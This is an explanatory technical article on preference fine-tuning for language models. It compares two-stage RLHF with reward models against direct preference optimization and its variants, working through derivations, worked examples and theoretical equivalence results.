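# Reward models in preference fine-tuning: whether a separate judge model is needed

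## Preference pairs, reward models and two-stage training

Preference fine-tuning is a late stage in training a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The model first learns from a very large body of text to predict the next token (a word or part of one). It can then continue text fluently but can still make up facts or ignore an instruction, so developers train it further on judgments of its answers. Usually a person or another model marks the better of two answers to the same question.

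Developers have two main ways of training on those marks. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) first uses them to train a second network, the reward model, and then trains the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which appeared in 2023, trains the language model directly on the marks, without a reward model. DPO is simpler and needs less computation, and researchers have argued since then about what the reward model adds. Both methods use the same data and, in their standard forms, make the same assumption about how people choose.

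### Preference pairs

The prompt is the text a user gives the model, and the response is the text the model returns. The model writes a response one token at a time, drawing each token from a probability distribution over all possible next tokens, so the same prompt can produce different responses. The probability of a complete response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The policy is the language model in training, seen as a probability distribution over responses. (The word comes from reinforcement learning, where a policy is a rule for choosing actions.) The reference model is a frozen copy of the policy from before preference training began. Normally it has already been through supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example responses that people wrote.

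A preference pair is a prompt with two responses, one marked as chosen and the other as rejected. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, take an example from PRISM, a dataset of people's feedback on several language models. The prompt is a question about whether the model knows who the South African president is. Flan-T5-XXL answered only "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa and suggested checking a recent source, and the person giving feedback chose its response. The label does not show whether the person cared about the name, the caution or the fuller sentence, or how much better the second response seemed. It also does not show that the chosen response is good, because every response to a prompt may be wrong and the chosen one only less so, as Lambert points out in *Preference Data*, a chapter of a textbook on RLHF.

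People are bad at giving consistent scores out of ten, though a score would seem to carry more information than a choice. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, found that people judging video games and simulated robots gave consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, had the same difficulty with text, and their experiments on synthetic tasks suggested that comparisons were almost as useful as scores. Comparing two answers is also easier than writing an ideal one, which is what supervised fine-tuning asks of people.

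It is less clear whether comparisons suit the learning algorithm better. Christiano and colleagues tested this by giving the algorithm the true total reward of each video clip instead of a choice between clips. Learning from comparisons worked much better on the simulated robots, probably because the rewards varied so widely in scale. On the Atari games, neither form of feedback was consistently better. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026) describes later results as mixed too, with pairs beating scores in some studies of mathematical reasoning and speech quality, but not everywhere. The main argument for comparisons is therefore that they suit the people who supply them. Labellers often mark how strongly they prefer a response, but developers usually discard that information before training. According to Lambert's *Reward Modeling*, Meta's Llama 2 team used the strength of preference as a margin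 in the training loss, then dropped it for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing improvements.

### The Bradley–Terry model

A preference pair contains no number for a training algorithm to increase. The Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, supplies one. It assumes that each response y to a prompt x has a hidden reward r(x, y), and that the chance of a person preferring response A to response B depends only on the difference between their rewards:

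P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Two responses with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of winning. A reward gap of 1 gives the higher-reward response a 73% chance, a gap of 2 gives it 88%, and a gap of 3 gives it 95%. No gap makes the choice certain. Christiano and colleagues compare the scheme to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings can be used to estimate how likely one is to beat the other.

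Only the difference between two responses' rewards affects the predicted preference, so the rewards have no natural zero. Rewards of 3 and 2 give the same prediction as 103 and 102. Comparisons between responses to the same prompt also cannot show whether a good answer to one prompt deserves a higher reward than a good answer to another.

The Bradley–Terry model describes people's preferences only roughly. Christiano and colleagues adjusted it by assuming a 10% chance that the person answers at random, because people make mistakes at a fairly constant rate even when one option is plainly better. A more basic worry is whether one number can represent a person's preferences at all. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 8* lists ways in which real preferences violate the axioms that would justify this: they drift during labelling, depend on framing, and can be circular at high complexity. Lambert still considers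 the Bradley–Terry form a useful approximation that often works well in practice.

### Building and fitting a reward model

A reward model is a separately trained network that gives a prompt and response a single score. Developers build one from a language model, which turns each token of the text into a list of numbers (4,096 of them in the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA) and uses a final layer to convert the last list into a score for every token in the vocabulary. They replace that final layer with a linear layer that has one output, a weighted sum of the numbers in the list. The network reads the prompt and response together, and the weighted sum at the last token is the reward. Because it starts from a language model, the reward model doesn't have to learn language from a few thousand comparisons.

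Training fits the rewards to the preference pairs by lowering the logistic loss:

loss = −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected))

This is the negative logarithm of the probability that the Bradley–Terry model gives to the person's choice. If the network scores the chosen response 2 points above the rejected one, the loss is 0.13. If it scores them equally, the loss is 0.69, and if it scores the rejected response 2 points higher, the loss is 2.13. Pairs that the network orders wrongly therefore change its weights the most, while pairs it orders correctly by a wide margin barely change them. Liu and colleagues observe that if the body of the network is held fixed, this is ordinary logistic regression on the difference between two lists of features. In practice, developers usually train the whole network.

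*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. About 40 contractors labelled the data. To save reading time, each contractor ranked between 4 and 9 responses to a prompt, and a ranking of 9 yields 36 pairs. Pairs from one ranking overlap heavily, and when the team shuffled them all into one dataset, the reward model overfitted in a single pass. Keeping all the pairs from a prompt together in one training step prevented the overfitting.

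The finished reward models correctly predicted 72.4% of the choices made by labellers whose data they had trained on, and 69.6% of those made by other labellers. The labellers agreed with one another only about 73% of the time, so a single score per response could hardly have predicted their choices much more accurately.

### Training the policy against the reward model

In the second stage the reward model stays fixed and the policy changes. The aim is to find the policy π that maximises

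average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where π_ref is the reference model. The average runs over prompts and over responses that the policy itself writes. The second term is the KL penalty. KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved from the reference model: it is the average, over the policy's own responses, of log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)), and it is zero when the two models agree exactly. The number beta (β) sets the price of moving. Suppose the policy has come to give some response 1,000 times the probability that the reference model gives it. The natural logarithm of 1,000 is about 6.9, so with a beta of 0.02, the value Ouyang and colleagues used, that response loses 0.14 points of reward. With a beta of 0.1 it would lose 0.69.

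Training is a loop:

1. The policy writes responses to a batch of prompts.
2. The reward model scores each response, and the program subtracts beta times the log ratio.
3. A reinforcement learning algorithm, usually proximal policy optimization (PPO), makes the tokens of better-than-expected responses more likely and those of worse-than-expected responses less likely, in small steps.
4. The changed policy writes new responses, and the loop starts again.

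*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) explains why the sampling is needed. Text consists of discrete tokens, so developers cannot directly differentiate the reward with respect to the policy's weights, as they would with an ordinary loss. Instead, they have to sample responses and score them.

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) gives two reasons for the penalty. It discourages the policy from collapsing onto one type of response, and it keeps the policy's output close to the kind of text the reward model trained on, where its scores are meaningful. Ziegler and colleagues also made the penalty part of the task, asking labellers to judge only the style of a passage and relying on the penalty to keep it coherent and on topic. Without a penalty, the policy can exploit errors in the reward and write nonsense that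 scores well.

The standard pipeline has three steps: supervised fine-tuning on written examples, fitting a reward model to comparisons, and training the policy against the reward model. "Two-stage RLHF" refers to the last two steps. A typical run with PPO involves four networks: the policy, the reference model, the reward model and a value function, which estimates how much reward to expect. For the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT, the reinforcement learning step took about twelve times as much computation as supervised fine-tuning, but under 2% of the computation used for pretraining.

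### Where the method came from

The reward model began as a way to save human labour. A reinforcement learning system may need thousands of hours of practice, which is too much for people to grade. Christiano and colleagues had people compare clips one or two seconds long, fitted a reward model to the answers, and used it to grade everything else. This cut the amount of human feedback by roughly a factor of a thousand. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips without a hand-written formula for a good backflip, using 900 comparisons that took less than an hour to collect.

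Ziegler and colleagues brought the method to language models in 2019, using a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2. Their labellers picked the best of four texts. About 5,000 such choices were enough to change the style of a passage, and people then preferred the tuned model's text to the original model's 86% of the time. Summarising was harder, and after 60,000 choices the models mostly copied whole sentences from the source.

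Stiennon and colleagues returned to summarising in 2020 with larger models, closer supervision of the labellers and a dataset of 64,832 comparisons. People preferred their 1.3-billion-parameter model's summaries to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model about ten times larger that was trained with supervised fine-tuning only.

InstructGPT then extended the method from single tasks to general instructions, and people preferred the answers of its 1.3-billion-parameter version to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues used the same 6-billion-parameter reward model for every size of policy, up to 175 billion parameters, so a useful reward model could be about one-thirtieth the size of the policy it judged. Training a larger reward model was less stable and would have made the reinforcement learning require much more computation, and in early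 experiments the 6-billion-parameter models led to equally strong policies.

### Two meanings of "proxy"

Lambert describes reward models as "proxy objectives" and preference data as a "proxy signal". The reward model stands in for the labellers' choices, which in turn stand in for the behaviour the developers want.

Developers can fairly easily measure how well a reward model imitates the labellers. They set some comparisons aside and count how many the model predicts correctly, and more data or a better network can raise the count. This test cannot detect faults in the labellers' choices, because a reward model that predicted every choice perfectly would reproduce those faults. In 2019, for example, labellers preferred copied summaries even to summaries written by people, and Ziegler and colleagues suspected that some labellers were using copying as a quick sign of accuracy. Stiennon and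 colleagues reduced this problem by giving labellers detailed instructions and regular feedback, until labellers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, about as often as the researchers agreed with each other. Even then, the reward model learns the judgment of a particular group. Ouyang and colleagues say that InstructGPT reflects the preferences of its labellers, and of the researchers who instructed them, rather than human values in general.

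Removing the reward model does not fix faults of this second kind, because a policy trained directly on the pairs learns from the same choices.

### What it means to do without a reward model

"No reward model" can mean several different changes. DPO removes the separate reward network but keeps a reward function. Rafailov and colleagues write that the policy network represents both the language model and an implicit reward. That reward is beta times the log of the ratio of the policy's probability for a response to the reference model's. Anyone with both models can compute it for any response and use it to rank responses.

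Supervised fine-tuning on written examples goes further and removes the reward function altogether. It makes each example more likely and has no term that ranks one response above another.

DPO still needs a judge to say which response in a pair is better, and that judge is now often a machine. Lambert reports in *Direct Alignment Algorithms* that a strong language model picks the winners in most of the popular datasets for DPO and similar methods. Some datasets are built without comparing the two responses in each pair. For the open models Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, developers took the chosen responses from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model and the rejected ones from a 0.6-billion-parameter version, on the theory that learning depends on the difference in quality between the two. This method still relies on a judgment that the larger model is better.

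| Training method | Separate reward network | Reward function | Judgment of each pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-stage RLHF | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| DPO on labelled pairs | No | Yes, implicit in the policy | Yes |
| DPO on large-model and small-model pairs | No | Yes, implicit in the policy | No |
| Supervised fine-tuning on written examples | No | No | No pairs |

The dispute over DPO is mainly about the difference between the first two rows. Both methods fit a reward function to the same preference pairs. The disagreement is over whether fitting that function in a separate network, and then using it to score new responses, produces a better policy than fitting it inside the policy.

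## How direct preference optimization removes the separate reward model

Two-stage RLHF searches for a good policy by sampling responses and scoring them. DPO avoids this search. For any reward function, an exact formula gives the policy that best balances reward against the KL penalty. The formula can also be reversed to find which rewards would make a given policy the best one. Rafailov and colleagues used the reversed formula to rewrite the reward model's loss in terms of the policy's own probabilities.

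### The best policy for a known reward

The second stage of RLHF looks for the policy π that maximises the average, over the policy's own responses, of

r(x, y) − β log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x))

Dividing by beta and reversing the sign gives an equivalent problem, which is to minimise the average of log(π / π_ref) − r/β. Since r/β is the logarithm of exp(r/β), the two terms combine into one:

log[ π(y | x) / (π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/β)) ]

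The denominator is the reference model's probability for a response, multiplied by a factor that grows with the reward. If the denominators for all possible responses added up to 1, they would form a probability distribution, and the average would be the KL divergence between the policy and that distribution. They generally don't add up to 1, so the derivation divides each of them by their total:

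Z(x) = Σ π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/β), summed over every possible response y

Z(x) is called the normalising constant or partition function. It depends on the prompt, the reference model, the rewards and beta, but not on the policy, so introducing it shifts the objective by an amount that training cannot change. The rest is a true KL divergence, which is zero when the two distributions match and positive otherwise. The best policy is therefore the reweighted reference model itself:

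π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses and beta is 1:

| Response | Reference probability | Reward | Reference probability × exp(reward) | Best policy | Log of best policy / reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.18 | −1.03 |
| B | 0.3 | 1 | 0.82 | 0.29 | −0.03 |
| C | 0.2 | 2 | 1.48 | 0.53 | 0.97 |

Here Z(x) is 2.79, the sum of the fourth column. The unchanged reference model would get an average reward of 0.7 with no penalty. Always answering C would get a reward of 2 and a penalty of 1.61, for a net score of 0.39. The policy in the table gets an average reward of 1.35 and a penalty of 0.32, for a net score of 1.03, the highest any policy can reach. With a beta of 0.1, the best policy would answer C more than 99.9% of the time. With a beta of 10, its probabilities would be 0.46, 0.31 and 0.23, close to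 the reference model's.

### From the policy back to the reward

Developers can't use this formula to build a policy for a real language model, because Z(x) is a sum over every text the model could write. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are more than 10^450 possible responses of 100 tokens. Rafailov and colleagues instead solved the formula for the reward:

r(x, y) = β log(π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x)

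The first term is the implicit reward. The second can't be computed in practice. In the example, log Z(x) is 1.03, so each log-ratio in the last column is 1.03 lower than the corresponding reward of 0, 1 or 2. The differences between the log-ratios are still correct, with C ahead of B by 1 and ahead of A by 2.

The Bradley–Terry model needs only those differences. Substituting the expression for r into σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)) puts β log Z(x) into both rewards, and the subtraction removes it. The negative logarithm of the resulting probability is the DPO loss:

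loss = −log σ( β log[π(chosen | x) / π_ref(chosen | x)] − β log[π(rejected | x) / π_ref(rejected | x)] )

This is the loss for fitting a reward model, with the implicit reward in place of the reward network's score. Both responses already exist as text, so the program only has to compute each model's probability for them, and ordinary gradient descent can then adjust the policy. At the start, the policy and the reference model are identical, so every log-ratio is 0 and the loss formula gives each response in a pair a 50% chance of beating the other. If training on the example reached the best policy in the table, the formula would give C an 88% chance of beating A, as the Bradley–Terry model does for a reward gap of 2.

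### Why both responses need the same prompt

Z(x) cancels because it has the same value for every response to one prompt. If the chosen response answered a question about tax and the rejected one a question about cooking, the subtraction would leave β log Z(tax question) − β log Z(cooking question), and the loss would contain two sums that nobody can compute. Z(x) also remains if the data is a single response with a score of 7 out of 10, since there is no second response to subtract. Rafailov and colleagues derived a version for full rankings of more than two responses, in which Z(x) still cancels because the responses share a prompt, although Lambert notes that people use it far less.

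*Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025) trains on single scored responses and makes Z(x) computable instead of cancelling it. It replaces each reward with a quantile, the share of the reference model's responses to the same prompt that score no higher. For any prompt, the quantiles of the reference model's responses are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so Z(x) always equals β(exp(1/β) − 1). The method still needs a reward model or some other scorer to give every response a numerical score.

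### What a training step does

Each step of gradient descent on a preference pair moves the policy's weights in the direction

β × σ(implicit reward of rejected − implicit reward of chosen) × [∇ log π(chosen | x) − ∇ log π(rejected | x)]

The bracket contains the change in weights that makes the chosen response more likely, minus the change that makes the rejected response more likely. The σ term sets the size of the step. It is 0.5 when the two implicit rewards are equal, 0.88 when the policy ranks the rejected response 2 points higher, and 0.12 when it ranks the chosen response 2 points higher. Training therefore concentrates on the pairs that the policy still ranks wrongly, as reward model training does.

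The weighting matters a great deal. Rafailov and colleagues tried unlikelihood training, a simpler method that raises the probability of chosen responses and lowers that of rejected ones without the weight. On a summarising task, it produced text such as the word "when" repeated dozens of times. The log-probability of a rejected response can fall without limit, so unlikelihood training can keep improving its objective by lowering it. In DPO, the weight makes the updates smaller once the model ranks the pair correctly by a clear margin.

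Beta determines how far the policy has to move to create that margin. With a beta of 0.1, an implicit reward gap of 1 requires a difference of 10 between the two log-ratios. The policy must then make the chosen response about 22,000 times more likely, relative to the rejected one, than the reference model does. For a response of 200 tokens, this is a change of about 5% per token. The loss depends only on the gap, so it can fall even while the chosen response becomes less likely, as long as the rejected one loses probability faster.

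### "Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model"

The subtitle of the DPO paper refers to the implicit reward stored in the policy. Lambert says people often miss this and assume that DPO trains a policy without learning any reward.

The idea works only if a policy can represent every reward function that matters. Rafailov and colleagues proved that it can by grouping reward functions into classes, where two functions belong to the same class if their difference depends only on the prompt. This difference changes neither the predicted preferences nor the best policy, so it doesn't matter which member of a class training finds. Each class has exactly one member of the form β log(π / π_ref), whose values in the example are −1.03, −0.03 and 0.97. The proof requires only that β is positive and that the reference model gives every response a nonzero probability.

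The theorem shows that a suitable policy exists for each class of rewards, but not that a finite network trained on a limited set of pairs will find the same function that a separate reward model would.

At the start of DPO, the implicit reward of every response is zero, and the policy learns its ranking from the preference pairs. The paper's subtitle, "Your Language Model Is Secretly a Reward Model," therefore doesn't mean that an ordinary language model already ranks responses by human preference. The code that Rafailov and colleagues published returns the implicit rewards along with the loss.

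### What disappears and what stays

DPO removes the reward network and the stage that trains it. It also removes sampling during training, which is the slow part of each PPO step, and the value function, which PPO uses as a baseline because its updates are very noisy without one. Rafailov and colleagues link the ideal baseline to β log Z(x), the term that cancels in DPO.

*A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) points out that direct preference optimization reduces the number of models in memory from four to two. Because the reference model never changes, developers can also run it over the whole dataset once, store its probabilities and unload it, which Lambert says cuts peak memory by half.

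DPO still relies on the Bradley–Terry assumption, so if people's choices do not follow a single hidden score, it has the same problem as a reward model. It also still needs the reference model, or at least its stored probabilities. DPO keeps beta too, but beta and the dataset together fix how far the policy should end up from the reference model, whereas developers using online reinforcement learning can adjust the penalty during a run.

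DPO still needs preference pairs, ideally with responses from the reference model. When the responses came from another model, Rafailov and colleagues first fine-tuned a model on only the chosen responses and used it as the reference model. This brought the reference model closer to the text in the dataset.

### The 2023 experiments

Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on three tasks, with models of up to 6 billion parameters.

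In the sentiment task, GPT-2-large had to continue the opening words of a film review in a positive tone. The team sampled four continuations for each of 25,000 openings, and an existing sentiment classifier, rather than human raters, labelled the more positive one in each of the six possible pairs. The classifier also supplied the true reward in the evaluation. Over 22 training runs with different settings and methods, DPO achieved the highest reward at every level of KL divergence. It beat even a version of PPO that trained on the classifier's own scores. That version had a perfect reward model, so its shortfall must have come from the reinforcement learning. The result is good evidence that DPO optimised the shared objective better than PPO did as the team ran it, but weak evidence on whether a learned reward model helps or hurts.

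The second task was to summarise Reddit posts, using comparisons that Stiennon and colleagues had collected. DPO and PPO both started from the same fine-tuned version of GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters. GPT-4 compared their summaries with ones written by people. DPO won about 61% of comparisons and PPO 57%, both at a sampling temperature of 0, where the model always picks the most likely next token. Unlike DPO, PPO got much worse at higher temperatures. On news articles, which neither model had trained on, DPO won 36% of comparisons with human-written summaries and PPO 26%.

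The team also asked volunteers to compare DPO's summaries with PPO's, and the volunteers preferred DPO's 58% of the time. GPT-4 chose DPO's summaries 47% of the time when instructed to judge only which summary better covered the important points, and 54% of the time when instructed to consider concision as well. The team used the second prompt for its main results because it matched human judgments better. The volunteers agreed with one another on only 65% of the DPO-PPO comparisons, so DPO's lead was real but modest.

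For single-turn dialogue, the team used Pythia-2.8B and Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset, which contains 170,000 conversations. GPT-4 compared each method's answers with the preferred responses in the test set. Among the methods that needed little enough compute to be practical, only DPO improved on those responses. The comparison lacked a working PPO baseline because the team could not get a publicly available PPO model to do better than the base Pythia model. As a rough stand-in for PPO, they took 128 samples from a fine-tuned model for each prompt and kept the one that a reward model scored highest. DPO did about as well as this method or better.

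The experiments showed that DPO, a much simpler method, could match the PPO of 2023 on small models. According to Lambert, DPO performed slightly worse than reinforcement learning in later studies that controlled for the training data. Adoption was slower than the paper's claim of almost no tuning might suggest. DPO came out in May 2023, and Lambert says in *Lecture 6* that people took until about the autumn to find the right data and settings, which included surprisingly low learning rates.

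### SLiC-HF, KTO, ORPO and SimPO

DPO was not quite the first method of its kind. Zhao, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *SLiC-HF*, had already trained a summarising model on preference pairs with this loss:

max(0, δ − log π(chosen | x) + log π(rejected | x)) − λ log π(target | x)

The first part of the loss pushes the chosen response's log-probability above the rejected one's until the gap reaches a margin δ. The second part is ordinary supervised fine-tuning on a target summary, which keeps the policy close to its starting point without a reference model in memory. Unlike DPO's loss, this one does not come from the KL-penalised objective.

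Zhao and colleagues compared a direct version of SLiC-HF, trained on the human comparisons, with versions in which a separate model ranked fresh samples. When an 11-billion-parameter ranking model judged the results against human-written summaries, the direct version won 83% of the time and the best version with a ranking model won 86%, though the same ranking model had helped train that version. The direct version was also less stable. Its summaries kept getting longer during training, and the team used the ranking model to choose which checkpoint to keep. Both SLiC-HF systems that human raters compared with an earlier PPO model had used a ranking or reward model in training. SLiC-HF therefore showed that developers could replace PPO with a simple loss, but gave weaker evidence that they could do without a judge model.

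Later methods change the data or drop the reference model. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, train on single responses that carry only a label of good or bad, such as a thumbs-up. There is no second response to compare with, so the loss compares the log-ratio of each response with a reference point z:

- for a good response, the loss falls as σ(β(log-ratio − z)) rises
- for a bad response, the loss falls as σ(β(z − log-ratio)) rises

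The reference point is an estimate of the KL divergence between the policy and the reference model, calculated by pairing prompts with responses to other prompts in the same batch to avoid extra sampling. It doesn't cancel Z(x) as a second response would. Ethayarajh and colleagues instead justify the loss with prospect theory, a model from psychology and economics in which people judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to a reference point.

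KTO matched or beat DPO on models from 1 billion to 30 billion parameters. With Llama-7B, it still beat DPO after 90% of the good examples were removed. Most of the labels came from splitting preference pairs, on the crude assumption that every chosen response was good and every rejected one was bad. KTO also beat DPO in a separate test that kept only one response per prompt.

In *ORPO*, Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024) combine supervised fine-tuning and preference training in a single stage. They had found that fine-tuning a model on chosen responses alone also made the rejected ones more likely, because the loss didn't penalize them. ORPO adds a penalty, −log σ(log of the odds ratio), where the odds of a response are P / (1 − P) and P is the geometric mean of its token probabilities. It needs no reference model, which halves the number of forward passes per batch. Judged by a reward model, ORPO's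 win rate against DPO on Anthropic's dataset rose from 42% with a 125-million-parameter model to 71% with a 1.3-billion-parameter one.

*SimPO* (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024) drops the reference model for a different reason. A model generates text using only its own probabilities, but DPO trains the ratio of those probabilities to the reference model's. Meng and colleagues found that after DPO training, the policy gave the chosen response a higher average log-probability per token than the rejected one in only about half of the training pairs. SimPO uses that average, multiplied by beta, as its reward, and requires the chosen response's reward to exceed the rejected one's by a margin. Training took about 20% less time and used about 10% less memory than with a standard DPO implementation. However, nothing in the loss ties the policy to its starting point. Meng and colleagues rely on a low learning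 rate and varied data to keep it from drifting, and acknowledge that it could in principle degenerate.

They also ran the other methods on the same data, tuning each one. The table gives the win rates of Llama 3 8B Instruct against GPT-4 Turbo on the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark, adjusted for response length. Llama scored 26.0% before this training.

| Method | Training data | Reference model | Win rate |
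|---|---|---|---|
| SLiC-HF | Preference pairs | No | 26.9% |
| ORPO | Preference pairs | No | 28.5% |
| KTO | Single responses, good or bad | Yes | 33.1% |
| DPO | Preference pairs | Yes | 40.3% |
| SimPO | Preference pairs | No | 44.7% |

In Meng and colleagues' comparison, DPO beats KTO and ORPO, although each of these methods beat DPO in most of the tests in the paper that introduced it. New methods usually win in their own papers, so these rankings deserve some suspicion. The comparison also used a separate judge model, PairRM, which picked the best and worst of five Llama 3 responses to each prompt to make a pair. When Meng and colleagues replaced PairRM with a stronger reward model, performance improved significantly. Lambert concludes that the choice among these algorithms matters far less than the starting model and the data.

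## When the two methods lead to the same policy

DPO's derivation from the RLHF objective guarantees the same policy as two-stage RLHF only if the policy can represent any probability distribution and training finds the exact minimum of the loss. Real networks and datasets are finite, so these assumptions can fail, and since 2024 theorists have studied which method does better when they do.

Whether the two methods lead to the same policy depends largely on the model class, the set of functions a network can produce as its weights vary. The true reward is the function that generated the labellers' choices. A reward model class is realisable if it contains the true reward and misspecified if it doesn't. A policy class is realisable if it contains the best policy for the true reward at the chosen beta. Unless stated otherwise, a policy is "better" here if it scores higher on the true reward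 minus the KL penalty.

### The equivalence theorems

*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) proves that the two methods have the same optimum if reward models and policies can express the same reward functions and optimisation is exact. Fitting a reward model means searching a set of reward functions for the one with the lowest logistic loss on the preference pairs. DPO uses the same loss to search the set of reward functions implied by policies. If the two sets are identical, both searches end at the same reward function. Reinforcement learning then looks for the best policy for that function, which is the policy DPO has already found.

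Statisticians call this the invariance of maximum likelihood to reparameterisation. If a coin lands heads in 7 of 10 tosses, the best-fitting probability of heads is 0.7 and the best-fitting odds are 7 to 3. Estimating the odds first and converting them to a probability also gives 0.7.

One version of the theorem replaces the reference model with a bonus for randomness in the policy and requires only the two conditions above. The other version keeps the reference model and also assumes that the network can express the policy DPO would choose from all possible policies. Neither version requires a large dataset or a wide range of responses, so with ten badly chosen pairs, both methods would reach the same poor policy.

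The shared-class condition may not hold even when the reward model and the policy start from the same language model, as they often do. A reward model scores the complete response at once, while an implicit reward is a sum of terms from the policy's next-token probabilities, so the same network body can express different reward functions in the two roles. The two models can also differ greatly in size, as they did for InstructGPT.

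Swamy and colleagues also point to the data-processing inequality, the information-theory result that processing data can't increase the information it carries about its source. A reward model fitted to preference pairs is a processed form of those pairs, so it can't contain more information about the labellers' preferences than the pairs do. Scoring the policy's new responses with the reward model adds no human judgments either.

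This argument applies when the policy and the reward model start from the same pretrained network and learn from the same pairs. A reward model trained on extra comparisons, or built from a stronger language model, can add outside information. The inequality also doesn't account for how hard the information is to extract. The rules of chess determine the best opening move, but nobody has worked it out from them. In Swamy and colleagues' own experiments, training with a reward model beat DPO even with matched data and starting models, and they suspect that the reward was easier to learn than the policy.

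### Must the best policy favour the preferred response?

*Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that the equivalence needs a further condition. For every preference pair, the best policy under RLHF must give the chosen response a higher probability than the rejected one. The paper calls this condition "essential for the validity of DPO's derivation" and states a theorem that DPO and RLHF optimise the same objective if and only if it holds.

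A prompt with two possible responses is enough to test the claim. Suppose the reference model gives the preferred response a probability of 0.05 and the other 0.95, the preferred response has a reward 1 point higher, and beta is 1. The best RLHF policy multiplies the odds of the preferred response by e, or about 2.72:

0.05 × 2.72 / (0.05 × 2.72 + 0.95) = 0.125

The condition fails because this policy still gives the worse response 87.5% of the time. It stays close to the reference model because moving further away would increase the penalty more than the reward.

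DPO's central substitution still works. The log-ratio of the best policy to the reference model is 0.92 for the preferred response and −0.08 for the other. The difference equals the true reward gap of 1, and σ(1) is 73%, the Bradley–Terry probability that a labeller picks the preferred response. If labellers choose it 73% of the time, the DPO loss is lowest when the implicit reward gap is 1, so DPO also gives the preferred response a probability of 0.125. Both methods therefore lead to the same policy, even though it violates the condition.

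Yang and colleagues accept part of this in their appendices, where they state that the substitution holds whichever response the best policy favours and that RLHF misranks the pair too. They maintain that the objectives differ, and they try to prove that DPO could lower its loss by moving beyond the RLHF optimum. However, their proof counts only the labels in which the preferred response wins. In the example, widening the implicit reward gap from 1 to 2 lowers the loss on those labels from 0.31 to 0.13. The other 27% of labels go the opposite way, and the same change raises the average loss across all labels from 0.58 to 0.66.

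The calculation also never uses the failure of the condition, so it applies equally to pairs that meet the condition, where DPO and RLHF agree by the same theorem. The paper therefore proves that the best RLHF policy ranks a pair wrongly when the reference model's log-probability gap in favour of the worse response is larger than the reward gap divided by beta. It does not prove that DPO and RLHF differ in that case.

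Most datasets have only one label for each pair, so the dissenting 27% are missing, and the DPO loss on a pair keeps falling as the implicit reward gap grows. A reward model fitted to the same single label has the same problem, because the cause is limited data.

To make the policy favour chosen responses, Yang and colleagues add a bonus to the RLHF objective. The bonus is a number γ times the gap between the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses. From this they derive constrained preference optimization (CPO), which subtracts a margin inside the DPO loss:

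loss = −log σ(implicit reward of chosen − implicit reward of rejected − margin)

margin = γ × (1/π_ref(chosen) + 1/π_ref(rejected))

In the example, a γ of about 0.09 would raise the preferred response's probability to 50%. The implicit reward gap would then be 2.94, although the labellers' choices imply a gap of 1. CPO therefore optimises a different objective from ordinary RLHF. Lowering beta to 0.34 in either RLHF or DPO would also raise the probability to 50%.

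The margin seems to help in practice. With Llama 3 8B Instruct, CPO won 32.6% of comparisons on the Arena-Hard benchmark, against 28.9% for DPO. The difference was larger when the team deliberately damaged the reference model by fine-tuning it on rejected responses. When those responses came from 20% of the dataset, CPO's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 27.6% and DPO's was 17.2%. The experiments did not include two-stage RLHF, so they can't show whether DPO's policy differed from the one RLHF would have produced.

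The derivation of CPO gives little support to the settings used in these experiments. It replaces the best policy's probabilities with the reference model's, and the proof that this is accurate requires γ to be smaller than β times the lowest reference probability of any response in the dataset. A 200-token response whose tokens each have a probability of one half has a total probability of about 10^−60, so γ would have to be far smaller than the 0.25 used in the experiments.

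Yang and colleagues also report that their condition failed for 45.5% of the pairs they measured with Llama 3 8B Instruct, at a beta of 0.1. They compared the probabilities of complete responses, and a response's probability shrinks with every added token. A pair can therefore fail the condition merely because the chosen response is longer.

### Four cases with unlimited data

In *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, Shi, Song and colleagues (2026) asked what happens when the networks can't express everything they need to. They assumed unlimited preference data and exact optimisation, so any difference between the methods had to come from the model classes.

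| | Reward class contains the true reward | Reward class is misspecified |
|---|---|---|
| **Policy class contains the best policy** | Tie: both methods find the best policy | DPO is at least as good |
| **Policy class is misspecified** | RLHF is at least as good | Either can win, but they tie if both classes express the same reward functions |

When only the policy class is misspecified, RLHF learns the true reward and then finds the best policy that the network can express. DPO chooses from the same policies, so it can't do better. It may do worse, because the policy that best predicts the labellers' choices isn't always the one with the highest reward. When only the reward class is misspecified, DPO finds the best policy, while RLHF trains against an incorrect reward function.

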